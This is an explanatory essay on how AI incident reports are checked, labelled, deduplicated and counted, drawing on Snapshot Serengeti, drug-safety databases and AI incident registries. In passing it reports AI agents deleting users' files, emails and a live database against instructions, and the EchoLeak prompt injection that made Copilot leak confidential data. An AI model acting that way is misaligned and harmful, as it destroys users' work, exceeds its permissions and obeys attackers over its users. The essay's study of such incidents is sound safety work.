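Volunteers on Snapshot Serengeti identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in Tanzania. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) describes 225 cameras that produced 1.2 million sets of pictures in three years. More than 28,000 registered volunteers and about 40,000 unregistered ones contributed 10.8 million classifications. They had no formal training and chose from 48 species and groups of species. The site stopped showing a picture if the first five people saw nothing in it, or once ten people saw nothing or agreed on the species. Otherwise, it kept showing the picture until 25 answers had named an animal. The species with the most votes became the picture's label.

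*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2016) checked the volunteers' combined answers against experts' identifications of the animals in 3,829 randomly chosen images. The two agreed on 97.9% of the images. Individual experts working alone matched the expert panel's final answers 96.6% of the time, slightly less often than the volunteers' combined answers did.

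The check slightly favored the volunteers. Two of the researchers made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the crowd or found an image difficult, so if an expert and the crowd confidently made the same mistake, usually nobody looked again. The 97.9% figure also excludes the roughly 6% of images in which volunteers typically reported more than one species.

Accuracy varied widely by species. The volunteers were right about every giraffe and hippopotamus, but accuracy was 70% for jackals and 50% for aardwolves, which look like small striped hyenas. Volunteers were more likely to miss rare species, and also more likely to report them when they weren't there. Accuracy was still low after 30 votes for civets, genets and striped hyenas, which volunteers often reported by mistake. This is roughly what the leopard calculation predicts. It matters for AI because the incidents people most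 want to find are also rare.

The same study shows how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining votes. Individual volunteers were right about 85% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the combined answer of five volunteers would have been right about 97% of the time, and probably more often, since they would seldom have picked the same wrong species out of 48. Instead, five votes gave 90% accuracy and ten gave 95%. Accuracy levelled off near 98% after about 20 votes. A blurred animal at the edge of the frame is hard for everyone to identify, so extra votes on it add little.

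The crowd's answer was more likely to be wrong when volunteers disagreed. Swanson and colleagues scored each image from 0, when everyone who saw an animal named the same species, to 1, when the votes were evenly split. The crowd was right on 99.8% of images that scored below 0.5 and on 85% of those above. A project can therefore send the second group to experts and accept the crowd's answer for the rest. Each project still has to check its own accuracy. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* reports that the same voting method was only 93.5% accurate on a camera project in the Amazon.

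Experts disagree too. In the Euclid telescope's search for gravitational lenses, astronomers graded candidates as definite, probable, possible or not a lens, and Holloway and colleagues found that some were much more optimistic than others. They treated the experts like volunteers, comparing each expert's grades with the average of the others' and adjusting for the difference.

### Ten readers and one witness

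Snapshot Serengeti volunteers can see the aardwolf they are identifying, but readers of an incident report see only an account of what happened. Their votes can check how an editor classified the report, but not whether it is true. Ten people could read the OECD's entry about William Baude's lecture notes and agree that it describes an AI incident, and they would still agree if Baude had been wrong about what deleted the files.

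Checking the facts takes different evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need. The most useful item is the activity log, which records all of the system's inputs and outputs: the user's request, the developer's hidden instructions, any web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and the actions it took. In Baude's case, a log should show whether Claude issued the command to delete the files and what it had been asked to do.

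They also want reports to give the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, so that someone can try to reproduce the failure. A report should list the tools the agent had and what it could do with them. An agent with permission to edit one document and an agent with control of the whole computer can delete the same file for quite different reasons.

Reproducing a reported failure shows that it can happen, which makes the report more plausible. Failing to reproduce it is weaker evidence against the report, since a model may respond differently to the same request and the web pages it read may have changed.

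Users can supply some of this evidence themselves. A screenshot is easy to crop or fake. A shared chat link is better because readers see a copy of the conversation on the company's own site. However, it may leave out hidden instructions, attached files and what the agent did on the user's computer. A conversation ID is more useful still, but only to the company, which can use it to find the full log. OpenAI lets users include one when they report a problem.

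The log may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Self-driving incidents took 170 days on average to reach the AIID. If chatbot incidents took a similar time, many logs would be gone before an editor could ask for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs longer where failures are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. That would help investigators, but it would also require storing more private conversations.

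Even a confirmed case can remain partly unexplained. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it, but outsiders can't tell from what has been published whether Copilot failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle that, but it doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

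The easiest check is to ask the person who reported the incident. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot with questions until they return the pilot's identification strip. An AIID editor could similarly ask someone who submits a case which version of the AI system they used, whether they saved the log and whether anyone else saw what happened. This is harder for the many cases that come from newspapers, because the editor would first have to reach the journalist or the person in the story.

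### How AIID editors decide

AIID editors have revised their written guidelines over the years as they encountered and discussed new kinds of cases. Paeth and colleagues describe four recurring difficulties.

It is often unclear when an AI incident began or ended. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is uncertain when officials began using the discriminatory parts of the algorithm, and the harm continued long after the accusations because some children went into foster care. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's incident template includes an "end date" but doesn't specify whether that is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

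Repeated events are hard to separate into individual incidents. When American regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, the reports didn't give enough detail to tell the crashes apart. Disinformation campaigns pose a similar problem. The editors gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, its own entry because there was enough reporting on it, but they record some longer Russian campaigns as single incidents.

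Sometimes no individual victim can be identified. In one entry, YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any one viewer was harmed, but the editors include such cases because they think society may have been harmed.

The last difficulty is missing information, especially about cause. Often nobody can establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. The company may know more than the editors but still lack the relevant records.

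### Why careful people choose different labels

Editors and researchers then sort incidents using taxonomies, which are sets of categories for questions such as what went wrong or who was hurt. The AIID hosts several. The taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies technical causes. MIT has one taxonomy for causes and another for areas of risk.

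The same incident can therefore have different labels that are both right. A chatbot's insult to a minority group might be classified as intangible harm in one taxonomy and as biased training data in another. Different incidents can also have the same labels. Ezell and colleagues describe two crashes involving the same type of car that could get identical labels for harm and technical cause, although one car braked unexpectedly and the other misread a stop sign.

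People also disagree when they use the same taxonomy. Readers who can't agree whether the loss of Baude's recoverable notes was a near miss would probably also disagree about whether it was tangible harm. Volunteers using MIT's causal taxonomy have to decide whether the harm was intentional, but Claude may have deleted the files on purpose, as a step in the task, without anyone intending harm. A clearer definition would remedy this better than asking a hundred volunteers, which would only show which reading was more popular.

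CSET's team revised its definitions, examples and procedures several times, which reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because they brought different cultural and personal experiences to the task. In GMF, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", copy the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. A later editor can then see why someone chose a label and change it if new evidence appears. Recording the evidence and reasoning seems more useful than a vote when most of the disagreement comes from missing facts.

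It is also slow. By 2024 annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of the AIID's 750-odd incidents, and GMF to 188.

### Eight models, two experts and ten incidents

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model for this labelling, so its June 2026 pilot compared eight models with two experts. MIT chose ten test incidents, one from each of its seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common areas. The experts could use only the reports, not anything else they knew about the incidents.

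The experts agreed with each other more on the EU AI Act's risk levels (0.56) than on severity (0.31). With the original instructions, several models reached the experts' level of agreement on three of the five taxonomies and were slightly below it on a fourth, but they were further below it on the EU AI Act.

To fix this, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially for answers that differed from the agreed labels, and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. They tried each clarification separately and then all five together, which brought Opus 4.6 up to the experts' level. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label on repeated runs 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

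The pilot used the same incidents to tune and test the instructions. It also had only ten incidents, so changing one label moves a score by ten percentage points on most of the taxonomies. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-labelled incidents for testing.

The experts' level of agreement is also an easier standard to meet than it seems. Suppose two experts initially agreed on six incidents out of ten and settled each of the other four by adopting one expert's label. On average, an expert's initial labels would match the final labels on eight of the ten. A model that matched six would count as reaching the human level, yet do worse than the average expert. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the experts chose the final labels themselves. It would be fairer to compare the model with a third expert who had no part in choosing them.

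### When every model makes the same mistake

Unlike volunteers, models can process every incident in the database within hours without getting bored, and can relabel everything when a definition changes. Their consistency also helps in studying trends, because a stricter editor joining the team won't cause an apparent rise in severe incidents. But a model can also make the same error on every similar incident.

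Taking a vote among several models is a weaker safeguard than taking a vote among people who make unrelated mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

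A formula from survey statistics shows why adding more models helps so little. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their combined verdict is worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.4 between judges, nine judges are worth 2.1 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that, in practice, nine language models judging the same material were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference.

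More sophisticated ways of counting the votes don't solve the problem. In the same study, Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared errors to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts. Choosing models from different companies may not be enough either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated link. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors.

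None of these studies used AI incident reports, and the Serengeti results show that human volunteers share errors too. Five models might still label incidents better than five members of the public. The important comparison is how often members of each group make the same mistake on the same reports, and MIT's pilot, with two people and ten incidents, was too small to measure that.

The Euclid search for gravitational lenses suggests a sensible way to combine neural networks with volunteers. The networks scored 68 million objects, volunteers examined about 300,000 of them, and astronomers graded about 30,000. The networks' top candidates went straight to the astronomers and included 60% of the definite lenses. Volunteers picked out the others that the search found.

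Holloway and colleagues also showed volunteers 50,000 objects chosen at random, regardless of how the networks had classified them. The sample yielded only one probable lens that the networks had rejected. At that rate, the networks would still have missed more than a thousand lenses across the whole survey, though a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

AI incident databases could do the same with fairly little effort. The OECD's models discard events that look irrelevant, and they do this before anyone outside the OECD sees the events, so a mistake that all the models share would not show up in the published data. If people read a few hundred of the discarded events each month, they would have a fair chance of noticing a common kind of mistake, though not a rare one.

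## Recognising several reports of the same event

A report can be accurate and correctly labelled and still describe an event that is already on file. A database that doesn't connect a user's post with news stories about the same event will count that event several times. Drug regulators face the same problem with millions of reports, and they have measured how well their solutions work.

### One patient, several reports

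A patient who collapses after taking a medicine may report it to the regulator, and her doctor may report it to the regulator and the manufacturer, which then files its own report. If the doctor describes the case in a medical journal, each company that sells a version of the drug may find the article and report the case again. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) lists all of these among the common causes of duplicates. Follow-up reports also cause duplicates when nobody links them to the original, for example when the doctor writes again to say that the patient has recovered.

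*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) found only five papers that had measured how common duplicates are. In VigiBase, duplicates made up about 2.5% of the reports from 2000 to 2010 that contained enough information to check. The share was 11% for cases taken from journals and 5% for deaths, and it ranged from 0.7% in Spain to 15% in Austria and the Czech Republic. In FAERS, the American database, between 66% and 87% of the reports taken from journals in early 2021 were duplicates. Even when the overall rate is low, the rate for one side effect can be high. For example, 28 of 141 FAERS reports that linked quinine to a dangerous shortage of blood platelets were duplicates.

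Duplicate reports often differ considerably. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (2025) found only limited agreement between duplicate FAERS reports on the details needed to identify a case. Staff at two agencies may code one reaction under different terms. The European Medicines Agency points out that the reaction itself may also change, so that a rash in the first report has become a life-threatening skin condition by the second. Software that looks for identical entries will miss such pairs.

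### Scoring a pair of reports

By 2005 VigiBase held more than three million reports, too many to compare by hand. *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data* (Norén, 2005) describes a scoring method for finding duplicates among them. The method uses a *hit-miss model*, which treats each entry in a report as correct (a hit), a random error (a miss) or blank. Software compares two reports field by field, including the patient's age and sex, the country, the date the reaction began, the drugs and the reactions. Agreement raises the score, disagreement lowers it, and a blank leaves it unchanged.

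Agreement on a rare value counts for more, because two unrelated reports would seldom share it by chance. The score is in bits, and in principle each bit doubles the odds that the two reports describe the same case. If a value appears in a share *p* of all reports, agreement on it adds about log₂(1/*p*) bits. In 2005, a pair of reports gained 1 bit if both came from the United States and 18 bits if both came from Iceland. Agreement on aspirin added nearly 5 bits, and agreement on the rarest drugs added 21.

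A mismatch lowers the score most in fields where real duplicates seldom disagree. A mismatch on sex lowered it by 3.2 bits, but a mismatch on a reaction lowered it by only 0.7, because people often describe the same reaction differently. Dates and ages didn't have to match exactly, and two dates up to 107 days apart still raised the score.

The same arithmetic works for AI incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database holds 6,000 reports and receives a new one about an agent that deleted a user's files. An editor compares it with one of the reports on file:

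- Both name a product that appears in 30% of reports: log₂(1/0.30) = 1.7 bits
- Both give the same day of the year: log₂(365) = 8.5 bits
- Both describe deleted files, which 2% of reports do: log₂(1/0.02) = 5.6 bits
- They disagree about the user's profession: −2 bits

The total is 13.8 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 14,000, but the odds start very low. Even if the editor knew that exactly one of the 6,000 reports described the same event, the odds that it was this one would start at about 1 to 6,000. The evidence raises them to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%, so the editor should read both reports closely before merging them. Agreement on a popular product adds almost no evidence, and without the matching date the probability would be below 1%.

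Adding up the bits is also accurate only if the fields are unrelated. If a faulty update deleted many people's files on 3 March, the product, the date and the kind of damage would tend to occur together, and the score would be too high. Norén's method lowers the score when two matching drugs or reactions often appear together. An AI database would need a similar correction for products and dates.

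Norén flagged pairs that scored above 37.5 bits. The threshold has to be high because each report has millions of possible partners, and some will resemble it by chance. In a test on 1,559 Norwegian reports, the method flagged 17 pairs, including 12 of the 19 duplicates Norway had already identified. Its *recall* (the share of known duplicates it found) was 63%, and its *precision* (the share of flagged pairs that were duplicates) was 71%. The seven pairs it missed had too little information to compare.

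The pair with the highest score wasn't on Norway's list, but Norwegian staff confirmed that two doctors at one hospital had reported the same case. The pair had looked like a mistake because the dates were ten days apart, the ages were 50 and 51, and the reports had no reaction in common, although six of the seven drugs matched. Counting it as correct raises the precision to 76%. Three of the other flagged pairs were mistakes, all involving one dentist who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in several patients.

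### Why the old method failed in two African countries

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, has used a version of this method, called vigiMatch, for over a decade. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong with vigiMatch and describes its successor.

The old version judged how rare a drug was from reports worldwide. A drug that is rare globally may be routine in a country with a large public health programme, so two unrelated patients there could gain many bits for both taking it. The country field made this worse, because matching on country alone took two Icelandic reports about halfway to Norén's threshold. Other countries that send few reports had a similar disadvantage.

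Barrett and colleagues dropped the country field and calculated how common each drug and reaction is within each country. Their software also finds dates in the written description of a case and checks whether one report cites another's reference number. Different agencies sometimes use the same simple reference numbers, and in an early check only 76% of the links based on them were right. Barrett and colleagues then trained one model for drugs and another for vaccines on pairs of reports that people had labelled, to learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

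To measure precision, they fed each model random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs as duplicates, and a doctor reviewed those. They measured recall on duplicates that the centre and four national agencies had already identified.

| Method | Precision | Recall, across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Old vigiMatch, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| New vigiMatch, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| New vigiMatch, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

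The drug model made only 46 mistakes in 20.5 billion comparisons, yet its precision was 54%. Real duplicates are so rare among random pairs that even this tiny error rate produces almost as many false matches as true ones. The recall figures may also understate the model's ability, because some of the known duplicates no longer had enough detail in VigiBase for a person to recognise them. A second reader disagreed with some of the doctor's verdicts, and their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

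The improvement was largest in two African countries where the old method had performed badly. In one of them, the old method had flagged 42,933 pairs of suspected duplicates among 19,042 reports. Removing the suspected duplicates would have deleted 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's total. Barrett and colleagues checked 15 of those pairs and found no real duplicates. The new method flagged 409 pairs, and six of the 15 they checked were real duplicates. In a European country, the old method did slightly better, with eight of 15 pairs correct compared with six of 15 for the new method, but the samples are too small to show which was more accurate there.

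An AI incident database that used English-language news to estimate what is rare could make the same mistake. Two reports from Kosovo about manipulated election videos might look like one event because the database contains so little else from Kosovo.

The European Medicines Agency requires a person to confirm every suspected duplicate. VigiBase users can hide suspected duplicates without that step, but the software groups reports only when each one matches all the others, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch*. If report A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, the three don't form a group. The software keeps the most complete report in each group as the "master".

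### False alarms and lost witnesses

Norén points out that regulators may look into a possible side effect based on only three reports, so one or two duplicates can create a false alarm. Duplicates can also hide a real danger by distorting comparisons between drugs. But merging reports of separate cases throws away independent confirmation.

An AI incident database might investigate whenever three users report that an agent deleted files without permission. If nobody connected them, one user's post, a news story about the post and a copy on a forum would count as three reports and trigger an investigation. But if three strangers lost files on the day of an update and an editor mistook their reports for copies of the same story, there would be no investigation, even though the second and third reports were the evidence needed to start one.

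A missed duplicate is usually easier to correct than a mistaken merge. If the duplicates raise an alarm, whoever investigates it will read the reports and may notice that they describe the same user. Nobody is likely to reread a merged record that never raised an alarm. When the evidence is unclear and the possible harm is serious, editors should therefore keep the reports separate but note that they might be related.

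Several people can also witness the same event. When a plane strays from its assigned altitude, the captain and the first officer may both report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA combines such reports into a single incident, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry*, so the error isn't counted twice. NASA still asks for both accounts, and its analysts presumably have to match them before removing the identifying details, because there is much less information to compare afterwards.

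An AI database can also count an event once and keep every account of it, but it should record which accounts are independent. Ten newspaper articles rewritten from one agency's story add almost no evidence to the original, whereas a user's screenshot and the company's own log are two separate pieces of evidence.

### Reports, incidents and variants

The AI Incident Database (AIID) files its reports under the incidents they describe. A *variant* is a separate event whose causes, harms and AI system are similar to those of an incident already on file. The database also has a category for *issues*, which are alleged harms that have not yet happened or that nobody has yet detected.

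One of the AIID's early entries shows why linking a report to an incident takes judgment. A robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 workers had been treated, and another said 24 had gone to hospital. Both could be true, but software that compared only the numbers would count two accidents.

Human editors make these links. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help by suggesting the right incident for each report. They used an October 2024 copy of the AIID with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, training their models on three-quarters of the data, tuning them on an eighth, and testing them on the remaining 475 reports. For each test report, the software ranked the existing incidents by how closely their titles and descriptions resembled it.

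The simplest method, BM25, matches texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight, much as Norén's method does with drugs. A second version added search queries written by a language model. *Cross-encoders* process a report and an incident together and score the pair. *Sentence transformers* convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists even if they share few words.

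| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 58% |
| Shared words and generated queries | 70% |
| Cross-encoders (two models) | 51% and 67% |
| Sentence transformers (three models) | 97–98% |

The best model's score fell from 98% to 77% when it had only titles instead of the full text. When trained on only the 571 oldest reports, it still put the correct incident in its top three 92% of the time.

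These results are probably better than editors could expect in practice. The average incident had four to five reports, so the model had probably already been given other reports about most of the test incidents. Editors also write an incident's description after reading the reports, so the description may include details from the report the software had to match to it.

A more serious limitation is that the software always suggests an existing incident, even when a report describes a new one. The 3,805 reports cover 815 incidents, so roughly one report in five must have been the first about its incident, and every suggestion for those reports would have been wrong when they arrived. Russo and colleagues excluded these cases by testing only reports that had a correct match.

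A similarity threshold would be the obvious remedy, and VigiBase offers an example of how to choose one. Researchers would have to test the threshold on reports of new events as well as on duplicates, preferably in order of arrival. The test should include many separate but near-identical events, such as two lawyers each filing a brief with citations invented by ChatGPT. Text similarity is likely to be least reliable for these events, because the reports differ mainly in names and dates. Until someone runs that test, the software is better suited to giving editors a shortlist than to merging reports itself.

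### A registry of how agents fail

Clearly separate incidents can also be worth connecting. Claude deleted Baude's notes, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete Summer Yue's emails, and in July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. A safety engineer would want to see these three incidents together, even though a duplicate detector should keep them apart.

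Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry for this purpose. It records how each event happened, including what kind of system was involved, how independently it was acting, what triggered the failure, and whether the AI acted or a person acted on its output. It also separates harm that someone suffered from a researcher's demonstration that harm was possible. An engineer can search these fields for earlier failures with the same mechanism, including those in other companies' products.

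The registry began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, such as security advisories, court records and existing incident databases. Software proposed links between candidates that had similar titles or shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or a company and date. A human curator checked each link and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records by September 2026. The registry lists every merge so that other people can check the decisions and reverse them.

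The records show a gap in how researchers test agents. In 92 of them, the agent failed without an attacker, as in the Replit case, and somebody suffered real harm in 87 of those. By contrast, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely known set of security tests, involve an attacker who hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent could pass every one of those tests and still delete databases unprompted after its release.

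The registry is less useful where the public sources contain little detail. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the agent's level of tool access in any of the 487 cases, and 390 records don't show whether a safeguard worked. That makes it hard to tell whether two deletions had the same cause or only the same result. A second reviewer checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so nobody knows how often two independent reviewers would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

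They warn against using the registry to measure trends, with good reason. Of the 336 records in their main analysis, 75 came from one security researcher's website. Removing them raises the share of cases with real harm from 24% to 31%. If that researcher published nothing for a year, that share would appear to rise even if the agents hadn't changed.

### One fault in a million conversations

Drug regulators have a natural unit to count, one patient's reaction at one time, so a thousand patients who get the same rash from the same drug are a thousand cases. The unit is less clear for an AI model because identical copies of it serve millions of people. If an update makes a chatbot give the wrong dose of a common painkiller, the chatbot may repeat the error in thousands of conversations. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether this is one incident or many, and how to count harm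 spread across many people or deployments.

An editor could count every event, every underlying fault or every person harmed. The choice can reverse a trend. Here are invented figures for one company's chatbots over two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers reported (events) | 200 | 900 |
| Different faults behind them | 5 | 3 |
| People harmed | 60 | 30 |

A newspaper could correctly report that failures had more than quadrupled, and the company could reply, also correctly, that it had 40% fewer faults and had halved the number of people harmed.

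Counting events is closest to the practice in medicine and is the right choice for calculating a rate, since each conversation is another chance for the fault to appear. But the total rises with the number of users, even if the product hasn't changed. It is also hard to obtain, because most conversations are private and few people report a bad answer.

Counting faults suits the engineers, because one repair may prevent every repetition, but it is a poor measure of danger. A fault that the company never fixes is counted only once, in the year someone finds it, however many people it later harms. The count is also easy to manipulate, because companies can define a fault broadly or narrowly. Invented legal citations could count as a single fault shared by every chatbot since 2022, or as a new fault in each release. A company that used the broader definition would seem to have a better record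 than an equally careless rival that used the narrower one.

The public probably cares most about the number of people harmed. Counting them rightly gives more weight to a failure that injures fifty people than to one that injures a single person. But one large accident can dominate a year's total, and near misses aren't counted at all. The measure also works badly for harms that nobody can trace to individuals, such as the effect of a fake video on an election.

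Existing databases mix these units. The Agent Incident Registry has one record for a single user's lost database and one for an entire malware campaign, however many computers it infected. The AIID has recorded some long disinformation campaigns as single incidents and given individual deepfakes their own entries. This is reasonable for looking up a case, but the total number of records has no clear meaning.

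A database could keep a record for each event, note how many people were harmed, and link events that seem to come from the same fault. Anyone could then count the events, the people harmed, or the faults. When a fault recurs too often for editors to log each event, they could add the company's own estimate of the number of events, clearly marked as an estimate.

European medical case reports already have one field for linking other reports of the same case and another for linking distinct cases that have something in common, such as those of the dentist's patients. The AIID's variants could serve as the second kind of link, provided that editors treat a shared fault as a hypothesis. If a company's logs later showed that two agents had deleted files for different reasons, an editor could remove the link without losing the record of either event.

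## Finding a signal when exposure is unknown

Thirty reports of an AI model deleting files without permission may be alarming or trivial, depending on how often people give that model access to their files, which outsiders usually don't know. Drug regulators have a similar problem. They often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare shares of reports instead. If 3% of the reports about one drug describe liver damage, but only 0.5% of the reports about all other drugs do, that drug should be examined more closely. Regulators call this kind of excess *disproportionality*.

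A widely used drug tends to attract more reports of every kind, so the method uses a drug's total number of reports as a proxy for the number of people taking it. This proxy is crude but often the best available.

### Three ways to compare shares

Take an invented database of 10,000 reports about AI models, 1,000 of them about Model A:

| | Unauthorised deletion | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
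| Model A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other models | 60 | 8,940 | 9,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) takes the share of Model A's reports that describe a deletion and divides it by the same share for all other models:

(30 / 1,000) / (60 / 9,000) = 4.5

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this measure with Britain's Yellow Card reports.

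The *reporting odds ratio* compares deletions with everything else in each row, instead of with the row's total:

(30 / 970) / (60 / 8,940) = 4.6

Rothman, Lanes and Sacks (2004) argued for this version in *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*. The two results are close here because deletions are a small part of both rows.

The *information component* compares the actual number of reports with the expected number. Deletions make up 90 of the 10,000 reports, or 0.9%, so Model A's 1,000 reports would include about nine deletions if it were typical. They include 30, or 3.3 times as many. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.7. A typical model would score zero, and each additional point doubles the ratio.

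A PRR of 4.5 doesn't mean that Model A is 4.5 times as likely to delete a file. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that these measures can't estimate a risk or establish a cause. Model A's ratio could rise because the model had improved. If the company fixed other faults and received 500 fewer complaints about them, the same 30 deletion reports would be out of 500 instead of 1,000, and the PRR would double to 9.

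### Why Bayesian versions shrink small counts

Suppose one of the other models, Model Z, has only 11 reports, and one of them describes a deletion. The expected number of deletion reports is about 0.1, so Model Z has about ten times as many as expected. A list sorted by that ratio would put Model Z far above Model A because of a single report.

Bayesian methods start by assuming that each model is probably typical, and move away from that assumption as reports accumulate. One report moves the estimate a little, while 30 move it a lot. The simplest way to do this is to add half a report to both the observed and the expected number:

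- Model Z: (1 + 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.5) = 2.5
- Model A: (30 + 0.5) / (9 + 0.5) = 3.2

Model A is now ahead, though its own ratio has hardly changed. *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2017) describes the World Health Organization's original information component as the logarithm of this adjusted ratio. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more elaborate method based on the same idea, and the two performed about equally well in the paper's tests.

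Analysts can also allow for small numbers by using the lower end of a confidence interval. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and muscle breakdown, gives the usual formula for the odds ratio. With *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as the four counts in the table, read row by row, the 95% interval is:

exp(ln(odds ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

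The range is 3.0 to 7.2 for Model A and 1.4 to 88 for Model Z. Model Z's range is so wide that we learn almost nothing from it, but its lower end is still above 1, so analysts usually require a minimum number of reports as well.

### When a ratio becomes an alert

Evans and colleagues required a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four counts in the table differ from those expected if the rows and columns were unrelated. Chance alone would produce a value of 4 or more about 5% of the time. Model A has a chi-squared value of 55 and easily passes all three tests.

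Researchers still use these thresholds, but many choose others. *Disproportionality Analysis of Adverse Events Associated with IL-1 Inhibitors* required three reports and an interval entirely above 1. The muscle-breakdown study required more than 100 reports, so Model A's 30 reports would not have counted as a signal.

The choice of threshold matters more than that of measure, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). If it is too low, reviewers waste time on false alarms, and if it is too high, they find real side effects late or never. The agency recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports, not a higher ratio. A drug that raises a risk only modestly may have a ratio barely above 1, and a strict threshold for the ratio would miss it however many reports arrived.

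Duplicate reports can be enough to meet every threshold. If Model A's 30 reports describe only eight separate deletions, counting each deletion once lowers its PRR to about 1.2, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.6 to 2.6, so there would be no reason to investigate. This assumes that the other models' 60 reports describe 60 separate deletions. If those reports contained the same proportion of duplicates, removing all the duplicates would leave the PRR at about 4.6. Duplicates distort the results most when they concern one product and one kind of event, and a widely covered news story tends to produce duplicates like these.

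### How well the ratios pick out real side effects

Harpaz and colleagues tested the method on about six million American drug reports. They used a list of 165 established side effects and 234 controls, which paired a drug with an event it almost certainly didn't cause. The events were heart attacks, kidney failure, liver injury and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. They dropped 40 of the controls because others had questioned them, and 12 more pairs because they lacked data.

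Scores based on the reports ranked a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen control about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding insurance claims and the search histories of 80 million people raised the figure to 87%. Someone who searches for a drug and later for a symptom may never file a report, so searches can provide evidence that the reports lack.

These figures are probably too high, as Harpaz and colleagues acknowledge, because experts often rely on spontaneous reports when they decide which side effects are real. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 62 side effects that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013, using only data from before each change. Even when they combined several sources and accepted false alarms on up to 30% of the controls, about one in ten of these side effects went undetected.

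The tests also make screening look easier than it is. Almost half of the drug-event pairs in the tests were real side effects, but the share is much smaller among all the pairs an agency screens. As with the leopards, most alerts can be false even when the method is fairly accurate.

### What people do with an alert

At the European Medicines Agency, reviewers use an alert only to decide which reports to read. They may find that the patients had another illness, or that the reaction is a known effect of similar drugs. They may also look for evidence outside the database.

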